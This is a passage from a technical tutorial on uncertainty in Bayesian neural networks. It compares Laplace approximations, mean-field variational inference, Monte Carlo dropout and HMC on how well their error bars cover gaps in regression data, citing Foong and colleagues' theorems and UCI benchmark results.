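A standard score of 6.40 implies an error bar of about 0.0004 near the training data. If linearised Laplace made errors of 0.02 to 0.03 in naval's gaps, as Ober and Rasmussen's MAP networks did, its error bar there must have been about 0.003 to 0.005, or roughly 8 to 12 times as wide as near the data. So its uncertainty did grow in the gaps, but its typical error there was about six times its error bar.

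The output in this dataset is a decay coefficient for part of a ship's gas turbine and always lies between 0.95 and 1. A model that ignored the inputs and predicted a uniform distribution over that range would score $\log 20$, or about 3.0 nats. Linearised Laplace scored almost 19 nats lower in the gaps.

The prior may explain part of the shortfall. Foong and colleagues tried prior standard deviations of 1 and 2 for the weights and chose between them using validation data from outside the gap. If the error bars in the gaps of the naval dataset had been twice as wide, the score would have been about −1.

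The comparison with MAP may also be partly confounded, because MAP was allowed at most 100 passes through the data instead of 400, which could have changed its predictions as well. Ober and Rasmussen's tuned MAP network, which has no in-between uncertainty, scored slightly better than linearised Laplace in the gaps of both datasets. Its error bar was about three times as wide on naval's standard splits.

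#### Why sampled Laplace won on naval

With one hidden layer, sampled Laplace scored 2.20 in the gaps of the naval dataset, nearly 18 nats more than linearised Laplace. Its score of 3.19 on the standard splits implies an error bar of about 0.01 at the data, about 25 times as wide as linearised Laplace's, so an error of 0.02 lowers the score by only 2 nats. Foong and colleagues fitted the noise variance by maximum likelihood for both versions, so most of the extra width probably comes from the scatter of the sampled networks, although tuning the two separately could also have given them different noise variances.

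A method that fits the data much worse can therefore win on the gap score, but vague predictions didn't reliably help. Sampled Laplace lost to linearised Laplace on naval with two hidden layers, and its average score on energy was lower at either depth. On the standard splits, it didn't beat linearised Laplace on any of the nine datasets. Even its winning score of 2.20 nats is below the 3.0 nats obtained by ignoring the inputs.

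#### Coverage where there are data

Tailor and colleagues measured how often linearised Laplace's intervals contained the test outputs on ordinary random splits. On the protein dataset, the intervals were too narrow, with the 90% intervals containing 85.4% of the outputs and the 99% intervals containing 94.8%. On the facebook_2 dataset, the 90% intervals were too wide. They contained 97.5% of the outputs and were four times as wide as those from split conformal prediction. The overall scale of the error bars can therefore be wrong even near the data.

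### Smaller covariance matrices

Inverting the full matrix for $P$ weights takes time proportional to $P^3$. This is practical for the UCI networks. For ResNet-18, an image network with 11.2 million weights, storing the matrix would take about 500 terabytes.

If there are fewer data points than weights, one can avoid this matrix without losing any correlations. Immer and colleagues show that the linearised model is also a Gaussian process, with kernel $\alpha\, g(x)^\top g(x')$ for the prior used here. The Gaussian process gives the same error bars but requires inverting only an $N \times N$ matrix. A gap split of the energy dataset has 512 training points, and a network with two hidden layers has 3,051 weights and biases, so the inversion takes about 200 times less work. For large datasets, they build the kernel from a subset of the points. In their image tests, even 50 points improved on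 MAP, and more points helped further.

Most other shortcuts drop some of the correlations. For a network with one input and two hidden layers of 50 units, they compare as follows:

| Version | Correlations kept | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all | 7.3 million |
| Diagonal | none | 2,701 |
| Kronecker-factored | within each layer, approximately | 10,207 |
| Last layer | among the output weights | 2,601 |
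| Subnetwork (3% of the weights) | among the selected weights | 6,561 |

The *diagonal* version loses the cancellation that in-between uncertainty depends on, as in the single-unit network. Immer and colleagues also found that it performed worse than the full matrix on eight small classification datasets, with a lower test log likelihood on each.

The *Kronecker-factored* version replaces each layer's block of the curvature matrix with a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. It ignores correlations between layers, so in the single-unit network, where the slope $w$ and the kink $k$ belong to different layers, it would be as overconfident in the gap as the diagonal version. But it can represent the tent in the cubic problem, where three output weights cancel each other at the data. For a network with one output and constant noise, the Kronecker form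 of the output layer is exact. The Kronecker-factored version therefore keeps all the in-between uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer and adds a contribution from each earlier layer, calculated as if the other layers were known.

#### Choosing a subnetwork

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, keep a full covariance matrix for a small set of weights and fix the others at their trained values. They select the weights with the highest variances, which they estimate using a diagonal approximation that is crude but takes little compute. This approximation affects only which weights they select.

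They tested this on two separated clusters of points with a network of 2,600 weights. Subnetworks with half, 3% or 1% of the weights preserved more of the full method's uncertainty than the diagonal or last-layer versions did, including between the clusters. Even subnetworks of randomly selected weights kept some uncertainty there. However, they also reduced the prior precision in proportion to the number of weights, so the 1% subnetwork had a prior variance 100 times the full network's, which must account for some of the uncertainty it preserved.

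The subnetwork experiments used gap splits only for wine, kin8nm and protein. MAP had no catastrophic failures on these, so the results don't show whether a subnetwork would prevent the failures on naval and energy. On three of the six sets of splits (standard and gap), the score rose abruptly as the subnetwork included more weights and then levelled off.

In ResNet-18, the diagonal approximation selected weights attached to units that were inactive at every training point. These weights kept their full prior variance but had little effect on the output, so Daxberger and colleagues switched to an estimate that ignores weights with zero gradient on the training data. In a deep network, a unit could be active only inside a gap. Its weights could affect the output there, but the new estimate would ignore them because their gradients would be zero at every training point.

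### Default choices and recent results

Most practical versions treat only the last layer as Bayesian, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a widely applicable software library for the method, also recommends this. In its image classification tests of many variants on networks that were already trained, the last-layer version usually did better than the version for all weights. It added almost no computation to MAP, while deep ensembles, variational inference and sampling needed two to five times as much as MAP. The diagonal version was clearly worse than the Kronecker-factored one. The tests included shifted and unfamiliar images but no regression gaps. In such gaps, the last-layer version depends on features that training may have left without any variation.

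Other software has since appeared, such as *laplax* (2025) for the programming framework JAX. Researchers now mostly try to get closer to the full matrix while keeping the computation manageable. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) almost reproduces the full Laplace approximation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with a test log likelihood of −0.2499 compared with −0.2498. This result supports the approximation of the matrix, but it doesn't show whether the full Gaussian is close to the posterior.

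Researchers are still studying which weights to include in a subnetwork. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) compares new selection methods with Daxberger and colleagues' diagonal rule and with taking the last $k$ weights. For large pretrained models, a common choice is to freeze the original weights, train small low-rank corrections to them, and apply Laplace only to the corrections. According to *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), storing a rank-$r$ correction to an $m \times n$ weight matrix takes space proportional to $r(m + n)$. With $r = 8$ and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million weights in the matrix.

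Competing methods have also improved. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) reports better uncertainty estimates than Laplace on a toy regression problem and finds that curvature-based methods become slow as layers are added. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) found that sampling predicted better than Laplace on a small regression dataset.

Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* that neither full nor last-layer Laplace is ready for very large pretrained models. They also say that both change the network's predictions, which is true of sampled Laplace but not of linearised Laplace in regression. Their alternative leaves the weights unchanged and puts a Gaussian process on the activations of chosen hidden layers. Its mean equals the original activation, so the predictions stay the same. Its variance grows as the inputs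 to the units move away from those recorded on the training data. The error bar can then widen in a gap without any correlations between weights, provided the hidden layers respond differently there than at the training data.

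## Treating the weights as independent, and dropout

The simplest way to shrink a covariance matrix is to drop all the covariances. *Mean-field variational inference* gives every weight its own independent distribution, and *Monte Carlo dropout* removes hidden units independently at random. Both need little computation and often do well on ordinary test data. But in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, there are simple gaps between training regions where neither method can give much more uncertainty than it gives at the data on either side, however well the network is trained.

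### The mean-field objective

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions over the weights and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, each weight has its own Gaussian:

$$q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, m_i,\, s_i^2).$$

This takes only two numbers per weight. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{n=1}^N E_q\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w)\big).$$

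The sum measures how well networks drawn from $q$ fit the data, and the KL term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. The objective is linked to the posterior by the identity

$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \mathcal{L}(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so maximising $\mathcal{L}$ minimises the divergence from the posterior. This divergence is large if $q$ gives much probability to weights that are inconsistent with the data, but far smaller if $q$ only leaves out weights that fit well.

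With Gaussian noise, the expected log likelihood of one observation is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y_n - E_q[f(x_n)])^2 + \operatorname{Var}_q[f(x_n)]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This term therefore penalizes function variance at a training point as much as a squared error of the same size, but it doesn't include the variance in the gaps between training regions.

### The one-unit network with independent weights

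The network $f(x) = w\max(0, x-k)$ fits the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) whenever $w = 1/(1-k)$. With $k$ uniform on [−1, 0.5], its uncertainty was zero at both points and largest between them. Now keep the distribution of $k$ and the distribution of $w$ exactly as they were, but draw the two independently. The slope has the moments

$$E[w] = \tfrac23\int_{-1}^{0.5}\frac{dk}{1-k} = \tfrac23\ln 4 \approx 0.924, \qquad E[w^2] = \tfrac23\int_{-1}^{0.5}\frac{dk}{(1-k)^2} = 1.$$

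Write $r = \max(0, x-k)$. Because $w$ and $r$ are independent, the moments of their product factorise:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = E[w^2]\,E[r^2] - E[w]^2\,E[r]^2.$$

At $x = 1$, $r$ has mean 1.25 and mean square 1.75, so the variance is $1.75 - (0.924 \times 1.25)^2 \approx 0.415$ and the standard deviation is 0.64. At $x = 0$, $r$ has mean 1/3 and mean square 2/9, which gives a standard deviation of 0.36.

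| $x$ | Standard deviation, $w$ tied to $k$ | Standard deviation, $w$ and $k$ independent |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (data) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 1 (data) | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

Uncertainty in the gap is now higher, but the network no longer fits the data. At $x = 1$, where the observed value is 1, it predicts 1.16 ± 0.64.

Training corrects such a poor fit. If the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the misfit adds about 22 nats to the loss for every observation at $x = 1$. Narrowing both distributions tenfold around $w = 1$ and $k = 0$ adds about $2\ln 10$, or 4.6 nats, to the KL term but cuts the misfit to about 0.2 nats per observation. The network then fits the data again, but the function's standard deviation is about 0.05 in the gap, at $x = 0.5$, which is slightly lower than the 0.06 at the data, at $x = 1$.

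When the posterior is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the best mean-field variances have a closed form:

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

This is the variance that each weight would have if all the others were known. The diagonal Laplace approximation also uses this variance. In the linearised version of the one-unit network, using it reduces each weight's variance from 0.5 to 0.01.

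Larger networks can also keep the fit by pruning hidden units, and Foong and colleagues note that mean-field training tends to do this. If a unit's output weight is fixed near zero, its input weights can return to the prior without affecting any prediction. This improves the objective because fewer weights need small variances, but it adds no uncertainty to the predictions. On the noisy sine wave where HMC's error bars widened between the two stretches of data, the mean-field error bars stayed about the same size throughout.

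### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout multiplies the output of each hidden unit by a random number $\epsilon_i$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. With one hidden layer, the network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, w_i\, r_i(x) + b.$$

Dropout training minimises the squared error averaged over random removals of units, plus weight decay. Ordinary dropout uses all the units for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout keeps removing units at random, runs the network many times and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty about the function. One can interpret this as variational inference in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all present or all zero, although the training objective isn't strictly a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

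The removals are independent, so the function variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2\, r_i(x)^2.$$

When $p = 0.05$, the standard deviation is 23% of the mean if a single unit produces the whole output, and 3.2% if 50 units contribute equally. The spread depends on how many units contribute and how much each one contributes. The amount of data affects it only through the fitted weights. Foong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in a linear model with a fixed dropout rate and penalty, this uncertainty doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

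The tent from the cubic problem shows why dropout handles gaps poorly. At $x = 4$, where there are data, its three units contribute $6c$, $-8c$ and $2c$, which sum to zero when all three are present. At $x = 0$, in the middle of the gap, only one unit is active, and it contributes $2c$. Randomly removing units breaks the cancellation at $x = 4$, so the standard deviation is about five times as large there as at $x = 0$.

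### Two theorems for one hidden layer

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference*, Foong and colleagues prove that these problems are general. Both results apply to fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs.

Theorem 1 is about mean-field Gaussians. Take two inputs $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ and a point $\mathbf r$ on the line segment between them. Suppose that one of these conditions holds:

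- The segment passes through the origin, and $\mathbf r$ is closer to the origin than $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ are.
- The segment crosses a plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle, and $\mathbf r$ is closer to that plane than $\mathbf p$ and $\mathbf q$ are.

Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(\mathbf r)] \le \operatorname{Var}[f(\mathbf p)] + \operatorname{Var}[f(\mathbf q)].$$

In the cubic problem, the gap from −2 to 2 satisfies the first condition. If the function's standard deviation is 0.5 at both edges, it can be at most 0.71 anywhere between them. An exact posterior has no such limit, and in the earlier example the standard deviation at $x = 0$ was 4.

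Theorem 2 states that when dropout is applied to the hidden units but not the inputs, $\operatorname{Var}[f(\mathbf x)]$ is a convex function of $\mathbf x$. The variance anywhere on a line segment is therefore no larger than at the more uncertain of its two ends. This bound is stricter than the mean-field bound and holds on every line.

#### The convexity step

Hold the first layer's weights fixed, and let $a_i(\mathbf x)$ be the input to unit $i$. If the output weights are independent, the variance of the output contains no covariance terms:

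$$\operatorname{Var}[f(\mathbf x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max\big(0,\, a_i(\mathbf x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b].$$

The function $\max(0, a)^2$ is zero for negative $a$ and a rising parabola for positive $a$, so it is convex. Each $a_i(\mathbf x)$ is a linear function of $\mathbf x$ plus a constant, so each term is also convex in $\mathbf x$. A sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex. This proves the dropout theorem, because dropout leaves the first layer's weights fixed.

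With mean-field inference, the first layer's weights are random too. Averaging the expression above over them keeps it convex, but the law of total variance adds a second part,

$$\sum_i m_i^2\, \operatorname{Var}\big[\max(0, a_i(\mathbf x))\big],$$

where $m_i$ is the mean of output weight $i$. These terms needn't be convex. But along the lines in Theorem 1, each unit's mean input rises towards one end of the segment (or stays constant), and the variance of its input is the same at equal distances on either side of the centre. Foong and colleagues show that the variance of the unit's output at $\mathbf r$ then can't exceed its variance at the end towards which its mean input rises. Some units rise towards $\mathbf p$ and others towards $\mathbf q$, which is why the bound contains the sum of both variances.

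#### What the theorems cover

Neither result depends on the data, the prior or the training objective, so a better optimiser can't help. The mean-field bound applies to any method that draws weights from independent Gaussians, including probabilistic backpropagation. To confirm the results numerically, Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 units directly to match a target variance curve with a peak in the gap. Both mean-field and dropout networks produced too little variance near the centre and too much variance farther out.

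The convexity step depends on the hidden units' activation function, and works for any whose square is convex. But Foong and colleagues (2019) mention a published mean-field network with radial basis units that seemed to have in-between uncertainty. Each of these units responds only near one location, so the weight of a unit inside the gap can stay uncertain without changing the fit elsewhere.

Removing inputs as well as hidden units changes the dropout result. The variance at the origin is then at most the largest variance at any set of points that surrounds it. There is also a new restriction that holds at any depth. With one input, if the function's standard deviation is below $s$ at both $x$ and $x'$, then

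$$\big|E[f(x)] - E[f(x')]\big| \le 2s\sqrt{2/p},$$

because with probability $p$ the input disappears and the network gives the same output at both points. The cubic goes from −64 at $x = -4$ to 64 at $x = 4$. With $p = 0.05$, a dropout network that predicts both values correctly must have a standard deviation of at least 10 at one of them, where the noise is only 3.

### Two hidden layers can do it, but training doesn't find the solution

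A second hidden layer removes the limit on what the two methods can represent. By Theorem 3, a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous target mean $g(\mathbf x)$ and any continuous, non-negative target variance $h(\mathbf x)$ at the same time, as closely as one likes, on a closed and bounded region. This holds for both mean-field Gaussians and dropout on the hidden units.

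For mean-field inference, the construction needs only two units in the second hidden layer:

1. Make all the earlier weights almost certain, so that the two units compute nearly fixed functions.
2. Let the first unit compute $g(\mathbf x)$, shifted up so that it is never negative. Give it an output weight with mean 1 and almost no variance, and undo the shift with the output bias.
3. Let the second unit compute $\sqrt{h(\mathbf x)}$. Give it an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1.

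The second unit leaves the mean unchanged and adds $h(\mathbf x)$ to the variance. In the cubic problem, it could output 4 at $x = 0$ and 0 at the training points. The weights don't need to be correlated, because the unit is inactive wherever its random output weight would spoil the fit. The dropout version uses two copies of a unit, with output weights of 1 and −1, whose contributions cancel unless dropout removes exactly one copy.

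The theorem covers means and variances at single inputs, but not how predictions at different inputs vary together. In this construction, every sampled function is approximately $g(\mathbf x) + z\sqrt{h(\mathbf x)}$ with a single random number $z$, so a function that is above $g$ at one place in the gap is above it throughout the gap. Such samples are fine for drawing error bars but bad for choosing several points to label at once.

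#### Training from a good start

Foong and colleagues then tested what training finds in practice. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters in two dimensions where HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process had agreed. Between the clusters, the standard deviations from mean-field inference and dropout were often about ten times smaller than those from the Gaussian process. At the clusters, they were somewhat too large. Adding layers didn't fix this. With a narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident between the clusters but even more underconfident at the clusters, especially in deep networks.

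Foong and colleagues tested whether the optimiser was failing to reach good solutions by starting it from one. They trained networks with two hidden layers for 50,000 steps to match the mean and variance of the reference Gaussian process, including its wide error bars in the gap. They then switched gradually to the normal objective and continued with it alone for another 100,000 steps. The in-between uncertainty disappeared again. A wrong model can't explain this, because they had drawn the data from the Gaussian process itself and fixed the noise at its true value. They conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause.

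The KL term suggests why. Fixing one weight to within a hundredth of its prior standard deviation adds at least 4.1 nats to this term, and the construction requires most of the earlier weights to be almost certain. The variance it produces is in a region without data, so it doesn't increase the expected log likelihood. A solution with a smaller KL term can fit the data just as well and have no extra uncertainty in the gap.

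### Choosing points to label on the naval dataset

The active-learning study on the naval dataset, described at the start, shows the practical cost. Foong and colleagues also ran it with dropout and with deeper networks. They retrained the networks from scratch after every new label and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. These are the test RMSEs after 50 added points:

| Method | How points were chosen | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
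|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process | at random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | by variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field | at random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | by variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout | at random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Choosing points by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third at every depth. After 50 rounds, the one-layer mean-field network's uncertainty was lowest at clusters near the origin that had never been sampled, and highest at distant clusters that had been sampled heavily. This pattern is expected from Theorem 1, since the inputs are centred and the clusters near the origin lie roughly between the others.

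Dropout failed for a different reason. Its uncertainty didn't fall at clusters it had already sampled many times, so it kept returning to them.

As depth increases to four layers, the error of mean-field inference falls from 0.94 to 0.31 when points are chosen by its uncertainty, but rises from 0.15 to 0.32 when they are chosen at random. With four layers, using the uncertainty is therefore no longer harmful, but it is hardly better than choosing at random. Across both methods, uncertainty helps most with three-layer dropout, where the error is 0.38, against 0.43 with random points.

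### Scores on the gap splits

Ober and Rasmussen ran both methods on the UCI datasets with fixed, untuned settings:

| Method | Hidden layers | Naval, standard | Naval, gap | Energy, standard | Energy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1 | 5.91 ± 0.04 | −1,318.01 ± 243.27 | −0.74 ± 0.02 | −83.48 ± 53.70 |
| Mean-field | 2 | 5.99 ± 0.08 | −1,090.67 ± 192.18 | −0.77 ± 0.02 | −11.93 ± 5.53 |
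| Dropout | 1 | 3.31 ± 0.01 | 2.46 ± 0.06 | −1.89 ± 0.03 | −20.71 ± 11.00 |
| Dropout | 2 | 3.91 ± 0.02 | −0.73 ± 0.55 | −1.34 ± 0.02 | −42.31 ± 23.94 |

On the standard splits, neither method performed very badly on any of the nine datasets, and mean-field inference without tuning roughly matched the tuned Bayesian last layers. Averaging over all the weights, even crudely, seems to protect against the overfitting that made the last-layer models dependent on tuning.

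Mean-field gap scores on naval are no better than those of a point estimate. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, Foong and colleagues measured −1,961.52 for mean-field inference and −885.51 for MAP. Most of the difference probably comes from the error bars at the data. Mean-field's standard score of 6.04 implies an error bar of about 0.00058, against 0.00077 for MAP. Giving MAP the narrower bar would lower its gap score to about −1,600, even with the same predictions.

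Dropout's seemingly good score of 2.46 on naval doesn't require any in-between uncertainty. The standard score of 3.31 implies an error bar of about 0.009 at the data, over ten times as wide as mean-field's. If the error bar stayed that wide in the gaps, an error of 0.0145 would give a score of 2.46. That error is consistent with the rounded RMSE of 0.01 that Ober and Rasmussen report. The same calculation accounts for the two-layer score. Both scores are below the 3.0 nats obtained by ignoring the inputs.

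On the energy dataset, one-layer dropout's error bars were wide, but not wide enough to cover its errors in the gaps. Its RMSE rose from 1.40 on the standard splits to 5.01 in the gaps, and its score fell to −20.71. Ober and Rasmussen believed this was the first catastrophic failure of dropout in the gaps of a real dataset.

### Does depth make correlations unnecessary?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend mean-field inference for deep networks. They trace the objection to MacKay, who wrote in 1992 that a diagonal approximation was "no good" because the weights were too strongly correlated. They argue that this is true of shallow networks, but that depth can replace the missing correlations.

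For example, a linear network with one hidden unit, input weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, and output weight $a$ has output $ab_1x_1 + ab_2x_2$. Suppose the three weights are independent, each with mean 1 and variance $v$. The products $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ share the factor $a$, so their covariance is $v$ and their correlation is $1/(2+v)$, which is just under a half when $v$ is small. The two-layer network with independent weights therefore acts like a one-layer network with correlated weights.

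Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three or more linear layers, every pair of entries in the combined weight matrix can be correlated. Three layers can also reproduce the Kronecker-factored Gaussians used as a compromise between diagonal and full covariance. Farquhar and colleagues extend part of this to networks with piecewise linear units. They also strengthen Theorem 3 by showing that with two hidden layers and unlimited width, a mean-field network can match the whole predictive distribution at each input, not only its mean and variance.

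Their experiments are mostly on classification. They ran HMC on networks with about 1,000 weights and fitted two Gaussians to one peak of the posterior, one with all the covariances and one with none. Leaving out the covariances made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones. On large image datasets, diagonal methods did about as well as methods that kept some correlations.

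#### The reply

Foong and colleagues answer that the two papers measure different things. Accuracy on image benchmarks and distances between distributions over weights don't show whether the error bars match those of the exact posterior under the same prior. They also point out that they scaled the prior differently and did not use *tempering*, which changes the balance between prior and data in the objective.

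Tempering matters for the one experiment in which Farquhar and colleagues show in-between uncertainty. They trained mean-field networks on 1,500 points from two separate stretches of a sine curve. The network with one hidden layer had no extra uncertainty between the stretches. The network with three hidden layers had some, though less than HMC gave. For the three-layer network they used a temperature of 65, after searching from 0.1 to 100; the standard objective has a temperature of 1. The plot shows a single run, and they present it only as proof that mean-field networks with in-between uncertainty exist.

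They have good objections to reading too much into Theorem 1, though. It doesn't cover classification decisions, and it applies only to certain lines, so moving the origin can mean it no longer applies to a gap. It also weakens quickly as input dimensions are added. For a whole box around the origin, the bound is the sum of the variances at all the corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the bound allows the variance inside to be 1,024 times the average at the corners.

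Still, mean-field inference also failed where the theorem does little or nothing to rule out in-between uncertainty. With five inputs and randomly placed clusters, it was often more certain between the clusters than at them, along lines the theorem doesn't cover. Networks with two hidden layers are the most direct test, because Farquhar and colleagues expect the restriction to stop mattering at that depth. On naval, which has 14 inputs, the gap scores of these networks were below −1,000 with ReLUs in both teams' experiments.

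The two sides agree that deep mean-field networks can represent the right uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues list reasons why training might not find it, including the need for very small weight variances. They also accept that mean-field inference doesn't do particularly well on small regression problems. Their case is stronger for large image classifiers, where nobody has an exact posterior for comparison. For regression with gaps in the training data, the evidence so far is against relying on depth to produce the right uncertainty.

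### Too wide at the data, too narrow elsewhere

Mean-field inference has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty, but Foong and colleagues found that it overestimated uncertainty at the clusters. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) explains how both can happen in Bayesian linear regression.

Use the notation of the Bayesian last layer, with $M$ fixed features, exact posterior covariance $V$ and $V^{-1} = \frac1\alpha I + \frac1{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi$. Let $S$ be the diagonal matrix of mean-field variances, $S_{ii} = 1/(V^{-1})_{ii}$. The total mean-field function variance over the training inputs is

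$$\operatorname{tr}(\Phi^\top\Phi\, S) = \sigma^2\operatorname{tr}\Big(\big(V^{-1} - \tfrac1\alpha I\big)S\Big) = \sigma^2\Big(M - \tfrac1\alpha\operatorname{tr} S\Big).$$

The exact posterior gives the same expression with $V$ in place of $S$. Mean-field inference never overestimates the variance of a single weight, so $\operatorname{tr} S \le \operatorname{tr} V$. The mean-field total at the training inputs is therefore at least as large as the exact total. For test inputs spread equally in all directions of feature space, the average variance is $\operatorname{tr} S$ under mean-field inference and $\operatorname{tr} V$ under the exact posterior, so the mean-field average is no larger than the exact average.

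Odgers and colleagues also prove that the ratio of mean-field variance to exact variance, averaged over the $M$ eigenvectors of $V$, is always 1, so overestimates along some eigenvectors balance underestimates along others. In the linearised one-unit network, for example, mean-field inference gives 1.99 times the exact variance along the direction that the data determine, and 0.01 times the exact variance along the direction that they leave free, which supplies the uncertainty in the gap. Since the ratios can't be negative, mean-field inference can overestimate the variance along any eigenvector by at most a factor of $M$, but there is no limit to how much it can underestimate it.

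#### Many weights and few informative directions

The overestimate becomes severe when there are many weights but the data inform only a few combinations of them. Suppose the data reduce the variance of one combination, in which all the weights count equally, to 1% of its prior value. The mean-field variance of that combination is 2% of the prior value with two weights, but 91% with 1,024, because the data barely constrain each weight on its own. Odgers and colleagues plot such a case, in which the mean-field prediction is nearly indistinguishable from the prior.

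Plenty of data limits the mean-field error at the training inputs. By the formula above, the average mean-field variance over $N$ training inputs is at most $\sigma^2 M/N$, the same bound as for the exact posterior. The error in a gap between training regions has no such bound.

A common fix is a *cold posterior*, which multiplies all the variances by a temperature $T$ below 1. In tests with 500 radial basis features on UCI datasets, temperatures below 1 brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones at the training points and at ordinary test points. The best temperature for points outside the training distribution was always higher, and often above 1. A single temperature therefore can't correct both errors, and one tuned on ordinary validation data would make the error bars in a gap even narrower.

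These proofs cover only linear models. For neural networks, Odgers and colleagues ran a small check on a noisy sine curve, where a mean-field network 512 units wide had much wider error bars at the data than one 16 units wide. They also cite a 2022 result by Coker and colleagues that the predictions of certain mean-field networks return to the prior as the networks widen, even at the data.

### Keeping some of the correlations

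To test whether independence is the problem, Foong and colleagues restored all the covariances between weights in networks with one hidden layer and left the rest of the method unchanged. On the gap splits, the version with tanh units scored 2.18 ± 0.13 on naval and −9.22 ± 4.18 on energy, compared with −385.33 and −100.16 for mean-field inference. But on the standard splits of naval, it scored 3.37, compared with 5.79 for mean-field inference. Some of the improvement in the gaps must therefore come from wider error bars everywhere. Foong and colleagues suspect that the covariances made optimisation difficult. They didn't try two hidden layers because training took too long.

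Researchers have therefore looked for families that keep only the useful correlations. One option is to add a low-rank matrix to the diagonal covariance. The covariance of the tent's three output weights is $\tau^2 uu^\top$ with $u = (1, -2, 1)$, which has rank one. Adding a rank-one matrix could therefore be enough to represent it, as long as training also made the independent variances small.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) puts the low-rank structure into the weights themselves. It writes each $m \times n$ weight matrix as

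$$W = AB^\top,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ columns, and gives every entry of $A$ and $B$ an independent Gaussian. Two weights in the same row of $W$ share entries of $A$, and two in the same column share entries of $B$, so they can be correlated. Weights that share neither a row nor a column remain uncorrelated. For a 50 × 50 layer with $r = 5$, this takes 1,000 numbers, compared with 5,000 for ordinary mean-field inference.

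Two columns would be enough to produce the tent. One represents the fitted function. In the other, the entries of one factor are fixed at 1, −2 and 1, and the single entry of the other factor has mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The network's output then varies by a random multiple of the tent, as in the one-weight model of the cubic problem. This is the mechanism that Farquhar and colleagues describe, since $AB^\top$ is two linear layers with independent weights, so there is the same doubt about whether training would find such a solution when uncertainty in the gap does not improve the objective.

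Odgers and colleagues suggest that the excess variance at the data may explain why recent families without the independence assumption, such as VIKING (Fadel and colleagues, 2025), do well. If they are right, a structured family could improve ordinary test scores just by reducing this excess variance, so those scores can't show whether it has also recovered the uncertainty in the gaps between training regions.

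The low-rank method has been tested mainly on standard benchmarks. It detected unfamiliar inputs better than mean-field inference and was often better calibrated. It was competitive with an ensemble of five ordinary networks while using up to 33 times fewer parameters, though the ensemble sometimes had a higher likelihood on familiar data.

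## Sampling, ensembles and priors over functions

Variational methods miss features of the posterior that their family of distributions or their objective leaves out. Sampling draws networks from the posterior itself, without assuming a family, and the spread of their outputs at an input gives the error bar there. Training several networks separately produces a similar set with less computation, but with no guarantee that the set represents the posterior. One can also put the prior on functions instead of weights, which gives direct control over the uncertainty between training regions.

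### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws weights

HMC treats the weights as the position of a ball that rolls over a surface with height

$$U(w) = -\log p(Y \mid X, w) - \log p(w).$$

The surface is low where the posterior density is high. To get a new draw from the current weights $w$:

1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a velocity $v$ from a standard normal distribution, with one number per weight.
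2. Simulate its path in small steps of size $\epsilon$. Each step changes the velocity by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$, moves the weights by $\epsilon v$, and changes the velocity by $-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$ again at the new position.
3. Compare the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac12\lVert v\rVert^2$ at the start and end of the path. Accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$, or else keep the old ones.
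4. Record the weights and repeat.

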